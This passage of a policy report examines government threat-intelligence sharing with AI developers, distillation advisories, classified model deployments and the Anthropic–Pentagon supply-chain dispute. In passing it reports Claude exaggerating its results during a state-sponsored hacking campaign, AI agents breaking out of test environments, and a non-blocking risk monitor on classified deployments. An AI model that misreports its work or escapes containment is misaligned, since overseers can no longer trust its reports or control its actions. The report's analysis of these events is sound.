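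A warning must also reach someone who believes it. In September 2015 an FBI agent phoned the Democratic National Committee to say that Russian hackers had broken into at least one of its computers. The New York Times reported that the switchboard transferred him to the help desk, where a contractor wasn't sure the call was genuine. The hackers stayed in the network for months. A company whose security chief already knows the local agents is less likely to make that mistake. Those relationships may be the most useful thing a clearance gives a developer, even if the briefings are of little interest.

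### How a warning loses its content

Suppose the NSA intercepts messages showing that a foreign intelligence service has bribed a technician who maintains the cooling system at a developer's data centre. He will plug a small device into a server in the second week of March so that hackers can copy the weights of an unreleased model. The table shows how this invented warning might change as it is passed on.

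| Version | What it contains | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Original report, Top Secret | The service, the technician's name, the building, the week, the target and the intercepted messages | Nothing, because nobody there sees it |
| Secret briefing to cleared staff | A foreign service has recruited someone at a contractor with access to one of the company's data centres | Check every contractor with access, without telling most staff why |
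| One-off disclosure to an uncleared executive | Foreign spies may try to enter a data centre soon | Tighten security, without explaining it to colleagues |
| Version without sources | Foreign services have used maintenance contractors to reach AI developers' equipment | Warn all staff and contractors |
| Public advisory | AI developers should check the people their suppliers send | Add the advice to a long list |

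The technician's name is removed from the report first because very few people know it. If he suddenly loses his access badge, the foreign service may guess that someone is reading its messages. The week is removed for the same reason. If 60 contractors can enter each of the company's five data centres, the company would have to check 300 contractors using the Secret briefing, but only one using the original report.

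An agency could tell the uncleared executive as much as the cleared staff, but it would probably be more careful with someone it hasn't vetted. The agency could also have the FBI watch or arrest the technician, and tell the company nothing until afterwards. The fourth version is the first that the guards and engineers who run the data centre can read, but by then it gives nobody at the company a reason to do anything special in March.

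### The NSA and the FBI

The NSA announced its AI Security Center in September 2023. The center is part of the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, which places experts in government. Its best-known products are public guides written with other agencies, including one in April 2024 on deploying AI systems securely and one in May 2025 on protecting the data used to train them. These could help a hospital installing its first chatbot, but a security engineer at a frontier developer would already know most of the advice.

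The NSA has not published a list of the developers it works with under section 4(c) of NSPM-11, so outsiders can't tell which companies receive secret warnings. According to Horizon, the NSA's AI Security Center does more than protect developers. It also works with CAISI on evaluations and advises a project on running commercial models on the most highly classified systems.

The FBI warns companies through its field offices and through written alerts, some of which it limits to particular industries. It also investigates crimes, which can make it slow to warn, because a warning may tip off a suspected insider or end the surveillance of a hacker. In October 2026, it was OpenAI that alerted the FBI, after the company found a recorder.

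Public warnings about insiders have been vague. After that arrest, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton told CNBC that foreign espionage was something private companies "need to be wary of", according to Frudd in The Epoch Times. That warning gives companies no details to check their employees against. Officials have been no more specific in public about the theft of weights, and no government has publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole a frontier model's weights. This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a government that knew of one might well keep it secret.

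British agencies also publish general advice. In October 2023 the heads of the British, American, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand security services met technology companies in California and issued joint principles for protecting young firms from state-backed theft. British officials then turned the principles into detailed guidance for start-ups and investors. Such public guidance would not include any secret warnings to Google DeepMind in London.

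### CISA's playbook

CISA defends civilian government networks and helps private companies protect theirs. In January 2025 it released a playbook for sharing information about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them. The playbook sets out voluntary steps for companies, the legal protections for those who share information, and what the agency does with the information it receives (CISA, 2025). Companies that report something can expect help, but the agency does not promise to brief them on classified information.

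CISA is in a poor position to expand on this. According to Horizon, by June 2026 it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. It has not published how many reports it has received under the playbook.

The legal protections are also shaky. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from many lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) explains that Congress extended the law only to 30 January 2026 and that the House then backed another short extension, to 30 September. In November, CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* gave December 2026 as the new expiry date. These short extensions make it hard for companies to plan long-term sharing programmes.

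The law may also fit AI badly because its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service. Distillation through paid accounts can look a lot like such a violation, although using fake identities or stolen payment cards would probably bring it within the definition.

CISA also needed a new forum for confidential talks with industry, and in July 2026 it created a council called ANCHOR-CI (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). The old council had protected participants from liability, but the new council's charter omits this protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Developers who share information with each other there may therefore worry about antitrust law.

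### The AI information-sharing centre

Banks, hospitals and water companies already have information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), where members report attacks and receive warnings. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed one for AI, which the Department of Homeland Security would set up with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

In February 2026 CISA official Nick Andersen said the plan for an AI information-sharing centre was still a "pre-decisional memo" with no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He wanted to avoid duplicating private groups, and officials were still weighing how much of the leadership should come from industry. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the centre would be the first of its kind for a technology rather than an industry. That may explain some of the delay,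 since almost every company now uses AI and officials would have to decide which ones could join. No public launch is known to have followed.

Andersen also said he wanted to get the centre right so that industry wouldn't create a parallel group. Six months later, on 4 August, an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations around Nvidia proposed such a group, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), as Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reported. Members would confidentially report incidents and near misses involving AI agents. This could help developers learn from each other's mistakes, but it wouldn't give them access to government secrets. In July, Hersman (2026) argued in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* for a new centre to pool intelligence on AI threats.

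### Gold Eagle

The Treasury-led clearinghouse has made more progress. Section 2(d) of Trump's Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a body that would find and check software flaws and coordinate repairs (Federal Register). The administration launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days late, and the White House (2026) said it had already begun receiving reports.

A senior official told reporters that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse would use closed frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Officials wouldn't name the participating companies, Gold (2026) reported in CNN's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) reported that it was unclear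 how companies would join or how officials would protect details of unfixed flaws. Protecting those details is important because hackers who stole them could exploit the flaws.

By August the programme looked more modest. According to Executive Gov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, CISA described Gold Eagle as a tool that screens incoming reports, removes duplicates and passes valid ones to the agency's existing system. Experts told Geller (2026) in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. Removing duplicates is useful when many people run similar models over the same code and find the same bugs. In September, Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* still advised companies to consider liability and confidentiality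 before joining.

AI developers mostly send information to Gold Eagle, reporting flaws that their models have found in other people's software. A developer might hear about flaws in software it uses, but it learns nothing through Gold Eagle about who is trying to steal its weights.

### Distillation

The most detailed public warnings have been about distillation, which is training a model on a stronger rival model's answers. The stronger model's developer may notice odd accounts without knowing who is behind them.

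In February 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. On 23 April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" copying of American AI models. The administration promised to share information about the attempts with American companies (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign*). The Lawfare article expressed doubt that the plan would worry the Chinese laboratories.

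On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory on how Chinese developers distil American models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) called it the government's most detailed public account of the subject. The agencies describe "transfer stations", a grey market of resellers who help customers get around developers' regional restrictions. They also describe teams that share premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and software that switches to another route when a developer blocks one.

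The agencies advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately run at full capacity, and to exchange information with cloud providers and resellers. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful as training data. This could harm customers flagged by mistake, who would not know why the model had got worse.

OpenAI and Anthropic probably already knew much of this, because they can see their own traffic. The agencies also claimed that Moonshot AI used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that the Chinese government probably knew about the copying. A developer would find those two claims harder to establish.

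But the dates in the advisory don't fit together. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek copied American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The American models they listed include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, while R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have merged several campaigns, since DeepSeek kept updating V3 during 2025, or they may have made a mistake. Readers can't tell which without the underlying evidence.

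Government intelligence could help most with threats that developers can't detect in their own logs. Some groups copy a model by buying records of other people's conversations with it. These are hard to detect because they come from ordinary customers asking ordinary questions. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, described this method as much harder to stop than direct attacks. An agency that watches the buyers might learn of the trade, but it would then have to tell developers without revealing how it knew.

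### The older programme for defence contractors

Since about 2008, the Defense Department has run a programme to share cyber threat information with its contractors. Contractors report break-ins to the department's Cyber Crime Center, whose analysts remove the reporting company's name and share what they learn with other members. Members with clearances can also receive classified information. In 2024 the department opened the programme to many contractors without a facility clearance.

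A standard contract clause also requires contractors who hold sensitive defence information to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. An AI developer with a Pentagon contract may have the same duty, but only for systems involved in the defence work. A break-in on the network where the developer trains its next model could fall outside the clause.

The best-known evaluation is of a 2011 pilot in which the NSA supplied classified signs of attack to help screen contractors' internet traffic. The Washington Post reported in January 2012 that Carnegie Mellon University had studied the pilot for the Pentagon. The screening detected 52 cases of malicious activity, and only two of these depended on NSA data that the companies didn't already have.

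That is only about 4 per cent, but the two cases could have been the most serious ones, and large defence contractors were already good at detecting attacks. The result is also old, and it concerns technical signs of hacking rather than tips about bribed employees. The Homeland Security Department later offered similar data to other industries. Its inspector general found in 2014 that the scheme had grown slowly and that the quality of the information was inconsistent.

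In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of improving AI developers' security. They rated voluntary collaboration, which includes intelligence sharing, low on both the security it would achieve and how likely companies would be to comply. Its only good rating was for placing little burden on industry. These ratings are expert judgements of voluntary collaboration as a whole, so they don't show what intelligence sharing would achieve by itself.

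### What developers tell governments

Developers can see what people ask their models to do, which intelligence agencies usually can't. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all publish reports on hackers and propagandists who have used their products.

Anthropic reported on 13 November 2025 that in mid-September it had detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations around the world. It believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers broke into a small number of the organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack. In the ten days after detecting the group, Anthropic banned the accounts, told affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities.

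Anthropic also wrote that Claude had exaggerated its results, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Security researchers complained that the report omitted the technical details, such as internet addresses, that others would need to look for the same attackers. The government may have received those details privately, but its knowledge of how much the AI did would still rest mainly on Anthropic's logs.

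Frudd wrote that another Anthropic report, published in September 2026, described Iran's government using the company's models to track and target US Navy ships, and a Chinese-linked operation using Claude to find and recruit Uyghurs who had joined the Syrian army. Frudd's summary needs some care, because The Epoch Times' sister outlet NTD was among the targets of the Chinese surveillance he described. The Navy would want such a warning before the public got it. Anthropic had already committed to giving federal officials advance access to threat intelligence, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

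Companies don't always tell the government about their own security failures. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details from employees' discussions about the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but didn't tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

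This account relied on two unnamed people, but it is probably right, because OpenAI confirmed the incident and said it had told its board, and it has not publicly disputed the claim about the FBI. Not telling the FBI was a poor decision. The FBI is much better placed than a start-up to judge whether a hacker works for a foreign state, and it couldn't do so without knowing about the break-in.

Later incidents suggest that the problem remains. CNA reported that AI companies took weeks or months to disclose several cases in 2026 of agents breaking out of their test environments, and sometimes did so only after independent researchers had discovered them. Trump's AI task force discussed national standards for reporting such incidents at a meeting on 12 November.

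### Why agencies share so little

Governments limit what they share mainly to protect sources, but they must also avoid favouring one company. If the NSA gives only OpenAI a warning that would also help Anthropic, Anthropic can reasonably complain. Under an executive order that President Biden signed in 2022, American agencies may not collect foreign trade secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage. An agency that learned how DeepSeek had cut its training costs would therefore have to be very careful about what it told DeepSeek's competitors. A public advisory avoids both problems because everyone gets the same text.

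Public advisories take time. The agencies traced the distillation campaigns back to late 2024, the companies complained in February 2026, and the detailed advisory came out seven months later. Officials may have warned developers privately before then, and the public dates don't show whether the delay came from investigation or declassification.

Nobody publishes how many warnings agencies send to AI developers, how long they take, or whether the companies act on them. Officials have measured similar sharing elsewhere. In 2024 the Homeland Security Department's inspector general reported that the number of threat indicators passing through CISA's automated sharing system fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022. Without exposing a source, the agencies could publish a yearly count of their warnings to AI developers and the share that contained information new to the company. The Carnegie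 Mellon researchers calculated that share for defence contractors in 2011.

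## What changes when a security agency is also a customer?

The security agencies that warn developers about spies and test their models also buy those models. As a customer, an agency installs a copy of the model, connects it to classified files and wants it to keep working, whereas a tester has the model for only a few weeks to look for dangers. Daily use may teach the agency things a tester would miss, but the sale also gives both sides a commercial reason to be careful about what they tell each other.

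### How the models reached classified networks

AI developers could use data centres that cloud companies had already built for classified work. Amazon opened an isolated cloud for Top Secret intelligence work in 2014 and one for Secret work in 2017, and Microsoft later built its own. In May 2024 Microsoft said it had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 in a Top Secret cloud with no internet connection.

Anthropic reached the same market through Amazon Web Services and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military. Intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude through Palantir since November 2024, according to the court ruling reproduced in *Anthropic vs. DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*.

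Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on 5 June 2025. The Pentagon had been using them since March, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to the order, Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance only after 18 months of vetting.

The table gives the main steps. A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement.

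| Date | Arrangement | Classification level made public | Published ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4 in Microsoft's isolated cloud, for intelligence agencies | Top Secret | None |
| November 2024 | Claude through Palantir and Amazon | Secret (Impact Level 6) | None |
| January 2025 | OpenAI model for the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos | Classified, level unstated | None |
| March 2025 | Claude Gov through partners' platforms | Classified, level unstated | None |
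| June 2025 | Pentagon agreement with OpenAI | Unstated | $200 million |
| July 2025 | Pentagon agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI | Unstated | $200 million each |
| February 2026 | Pentagon agreements with OpenAI and xAI for classified systems | Classified, level unstated | None |
| May 2026 | Pentagon agreements with eight companies | Impact Levels 6 and 7 | None |

The ceilings overstate the business. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's agreement in June 2025, it committed only about $2 million at the start.

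Los Alamos is a different kind of customer from the Pentagon. OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that scientists from all three American nuclear weapons laboratories share, and Los Alamos later moved the machine to a classified network. Scientists there use the model as a research assistant, separately from the laboratories' safety evaluations, and can use it with secret data that they could not enter into ChatGPT.

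### What the supplier copies and what it changes

A supplier puts a model on an isolated network by copying the weights, and the software that runs them, onto servers there. The copy doesn't learn from its users, and Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. To improve it, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the partners replace the old one.

Before each model replacement, the cloud providers and the Pentagon run their own tests. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, but it responds to feedback.

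Government customers also want a model that refuses less. A public chatbot can sensibly refuse to discuss how to break into a computer, but a military hacker needs one that will. Anthropic said that Claude Gov refuses less often when users give it classified material and is better at reading intelligence documents and cybersecurity data. In 2025, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix this.

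The commercial version of Claude has filters that can detect a harmful request and intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

Some of the work still requires engineers with security clearances. They can install a model, watch it fail on a classified document and suggest a fix, but they can't take the document back to the office. OpenAI said its February 2026 agreement would keep cleared engineers and safety researchers involved, and that its models would run only in the cloud with OpenAI's own safeguards. If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI will see more than Anthropic did. But only a few people will see it, and they can't describe it to most of the researchers training the next model.

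### What the company can no longer see

A developer can see who is using its public service, what they ask and how often. Anthropic used such records to catch the hackers who were misusing Claude Code in 2025. On a classified network, a developer can't see the prompts, so it can't tell whether a customer is breaking its rules. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found that the usage policy was only a contractual limit, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

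Most of what the company learns about how its model is used comes from conversations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software supplier about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports linked the complaint to the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, the morality of the operation or Claude's ability to do the job. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael still cited the episode as a reason for distrust, which will probably discourage other suppliers from asking similar questions.

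### The two restrictions

By January 2026, the Pentagon's version of Anthropic's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began in the autumn of 2025, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for its general workforce. Officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the term "any lawful use".

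Amodei gave technical reasons as well as moral ones. He told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes it possible to watch people in ways existing law doesn't address. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Officials replied that the military decides how to fight within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Michael said Anthropic told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. That would be a serious problem for a commander under attack. But Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy.

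### The ultimatum and the designation

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

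Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

Michael wrote a four-page risk memo afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth formally made the designation the next day under two different laws. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and said they were "very close".

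A security agency that can tell thousands of a developer's other customers to leave has far more power over the developer than its own spending suggests. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because defence contractors would also have to stop using Claude.

### Two laws and two rulings

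Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because a different court reviews each of the two laws involved. Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while her case continued. The appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the judges weighed what they called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in military supply during a conflict.

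The laws define a supply-chain risk differently. The one before Judge Lin, section 3252 of the military code, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August she ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition, that officials had skipped required steps, and that they had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. She said the Pentagon could still buy its AI elsewhere.

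On 25 September the appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority's central argument was that training Claude not to do certain things counts as manipulating the product's design, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition depends on what Anthropic does, not why, so the company's "noble intentions" did not help it, ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported.

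Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The rulings are compatible because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its own systems and from the work its contractors do for it. Other federal agencies may still use Claude, and Judge Lin's ruling against the wider measures remains in effect.

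On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are thin evidence for a forecast, and the court had not announced a decision when he wrote.

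### Whose argument is stronger?

The government first argued that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during a military operation. The company can't reach the copy on the Pentagon's network, so the claim was wrong and officials dropped it. They then argued that Anthropic might secretly build unwanted behaviour into the next version.

The second argument is better. Nobody can discover every refusal by testing a model beforehand, and a refusal in the middle of a battle could cost lives. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). But the same is true of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other companies'. The difference was that officials did not trust Anthropic. The government's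 lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

Distrust is a good reason to choose another supplier. Thayer (2026) makes the Pentagon's case on this ground in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He says that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

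It is harder to see why distrust also required banning contractors from using Claude. If officials feared secret sabotage, Michael's attempt to close a deal the day after the designation makes little sense. By the government's own account, a signed contract would not have removed the danger, because it told Judge Lin that Anthropic could tamper with a model whatever the contract said. The Pentagon had a strong case for ending the relationship and a much weaker one for calling the company a security threat, even though the appeals court found the law's wording broad enough to allow it.

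### Losing a contract and losing information

Three months after the designation, Trump turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. In NSPM-11 he told agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that American forces depend on. His order to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies also covers subcontracts, but he didn't say how many incidents would trigger it. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) expects agencies to turn the policies into contract requirements.

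The waivers that can preserve testing and threat-intelligence sharing are narrow. Each is limited to one year, and the agency head must report it in writing to two of the President's advisers within 30 days. The White House text contains no mention of renewal, and a company has no right to a waiver.

The official who decides whether a security agency can keep working with a company may also be in a dispute with that company. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so if the Secretary had just ended a company's other work and the NSA wanted to keep testing that company's models under a contract, the Secretary would probably make the decision.

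A company that lost all its classified contracts could also lose its facility clearance, because a clearance depends on a continuing need for access. Its cleared staff would then lose their access too. The company could still read public advisories, but it might have nobody who could attend a secret briefing, even though foreign spies would want its model weights just as much as before. This is the best reason for the threat-intelligence waiver, and it suggests that agencies should grant the waiver almost automatically.

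Anthropic's dispute with the government over drones and surveillance quickly affected its work with the NNSA. After Trump's post, the agency told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. The NNSA had also tested Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons and helped build its nuclear filter. It is unclear from Judge Lin's order whether that testing stopped too. If it did, the dispute interrupted the government's best-documented check on whether an AI model could help someone build a nuclear bomb.

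Anthropic's other government contacts continued. In April it briefed senior officials on Mythos, its new model with strong hacking abilities, and the NSA reportedly began using the model while the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, was fighting Anthropic in court. CAISI also appears to have tested an Anthropic model in June, under an agreement that did not depend on the Pentagon's purchases. Officials wanted Mythos, so they had a reason to keep talking to Anthropic. A smaller developer with an ordinary model would have less to offer.

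Agencies could avoid much of this risk by covering safety tests and security warnings in agreements separate from purchases. The government could then decline to buy from a company and still test its models.

### What a customer learns about AI progress

An agency that buys AI models can measure how well they do the agency's own work, which few outsiders can. In a hypothetical example, an intelligence agency gives every new model the same 500 questions, which its analysts have already answered. If the scores rise from 50 per cent to 60 and then to 75 over two years, the agency has evidence of progress that doesn't come from a company's announcement. Some of the gain might come from better prompts or software, so the agency would need to keep those constant. It can also use the questions to compare suppliers.

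Agencies could pool such results. In NSPM-11, Trump told security agencies to start shared exchanges of AI data and models by 3 October 2026, but no public account shows whether the exchanges include test scores.

As a customer, a security agency sees the finished product but doesn't normally learn what data and methods the company used, which training runs failed, what unreleased models can do or what the company expects to build next year. When the weights are on a government network, the agency can also learn the model's size and, if the contract allows it, have experts study its internal workings, but the weights contain no record of how the company trained it.

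Customers on classified networks may even have older models than the public. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to buy new models faster so that national security staff would no longer lag behind the public. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance could thus use an older model at work than the one on her phone, and learn more about the current state of the technology from her phone.

A customer may understand little about a developer's access to the model it supplies. After the Pentagon had used Claude Gov for about a year, Michael, its official responsible for research and engineering, wrongly told a court that Anthropic could probably shut the model off during an operation. The people running the network presumably knew that it could not, but either he did not hear this from them or it did not change what he wrote.

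A buyer checks whether a model is useful and complains when it refuses requests, while a safety tester looks for the most harm it could do. The buyer's preference helps testers in one respect, since a model that refuses less gives them a clearer view of what it can do. But a buyer has little reason to ask what would happen if an enemy stole the model.

Commercial pressure may also make suppliers less candid. Amodei told the Pentagon, a customer, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth answered that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Those suppliers may have had more reliable models, or they may have preferred not to mention the problem. In October, 17 former national security officials warned that the ruling could discourage developers from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn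 Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The ruling still leaves some room for a company to warn the Pentagon about a weakness without demanding a ban on the use concerned, but its sales team may prefer not to take the risk.

As a customer, the government can refuse to buy from a company that won't disclose how it trained a model or when it expects the next one, whereas CAISI has to rely on voluntary cooperation. In the negotiations that became public, the Pentagon used its bargaining power to remove restrictions on use. The published record doesn't show that it asked for advance notice of the next model's capabilities.

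## Could frontier AI research be made a state secret?

The Pentagon can classify what it does with a model on its own networks, but it has no simple way to classify the research that produced the model. A company's privately funded research, like its model weights, normally falls outside Executive Order 13526 on classified information. The order would apply if the government controlled the information, but it defines control as an agency's authority to regulate access. The order also tells officials not to classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.

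A government that wanted to make frontier AI research secret would have to use contracts, patent law, the nuclear secrecy rule, export controls or a new statute. American officials have tried most of these on other technologies, with mixed results.

### Contracts and patents

The simplest way for a government to make AI research secret is to pay for it. If the Pentagon commissions a model and classifies the project from the start, whatever the company produces under the contract can be secret, and the people who work on it need clearances. Aircraft manufacturers have worked under such contracts for decades.

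But a company has to agree to a classified contract, and the contract covers only the work the government ordered. If the company has already developed a better training method in its commercial work, it can use the method in the classified project and keep using it everywhere else. To make the method secret, an agency would have to buy the company out of the commercial business that depends on it. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI developers, worth at most $200 million each, are far below what that would cost.

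The government can use patent law to keep inventions secret even if it had no part in them. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret, usually for a year at a time, and can renew the order indefinitely. Inventors can claim compensation for their losses, but those who disobey can lose the patent and face prosecution. More than 5,000 such orders have been in force in recent years.

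The power to issue secrecy orders depends on somebody applying for a patent. AI developers protect their best training methods as trade secrets and don't need to tell the patent office about them. More secrecy orders would give developers another reason not to apply for patents.

The orders have also embarrassed the government. In 1978 the patent office imposed secrecy orders on George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who had designed a cipher device, and on a group of inventors in Seattle who had built a voice scrambler. Both complained publicly, and the government lifted the orders within months. In 1987 the office, at the Army's request, ordered the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir and two colleagues to keep secret a method of proving identity, although they were foreigners working in Israel and had already presented it at conferences. The office soon withdrew that order.

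### "Born secret" and the *Progressive* case

The Atomic Energy Act's "born secret" rule applies more directly to private work because it covers information regardless of who produces it. However, it is limited to nuclear data, which does not include a better way of training a language model, even if the resulting model could work out a warhead design.

The only serious court test of the rule against a publisher came in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist with no clearance, used published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants to work out roughly how a hydrogen bomb operates. He wrote an article about it for *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine. After a draft reached the Energy Department, the government sued to stop publication.

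On 26 March 1979 Judge Robert Warren blocked the article. He accepted that nobody could use it to build a bomb at home, but thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly blocking publication would restrict the magazine's freedom, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war.

The magazine appealed, and other people searched for the same secret. One researcher found a report with similar details on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. On 16 September a Madison newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. The appeals court never ruled, so it remains unclear whether the First Amendment allows the government to treat a private person's own work as born secret.

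In the 1979 hydrogen bomb case, the government won in court at first but still lost because too many people could reconstruct the information. Far more people understand how to train a large AI model than understood hydrogen bombs then.

### The NSA and the cryptographers

Cryptography is probably a closer comparison with AI. Intelligence agencies dominated the subject until university researchers began making important discoveries in the 1970s. In 1977 an NSA employee, who said he was writing privately, warned an engineering society that presenting cryptography papers to an international audience could break arms export rules. The researchers took legal advice and presented the papers.

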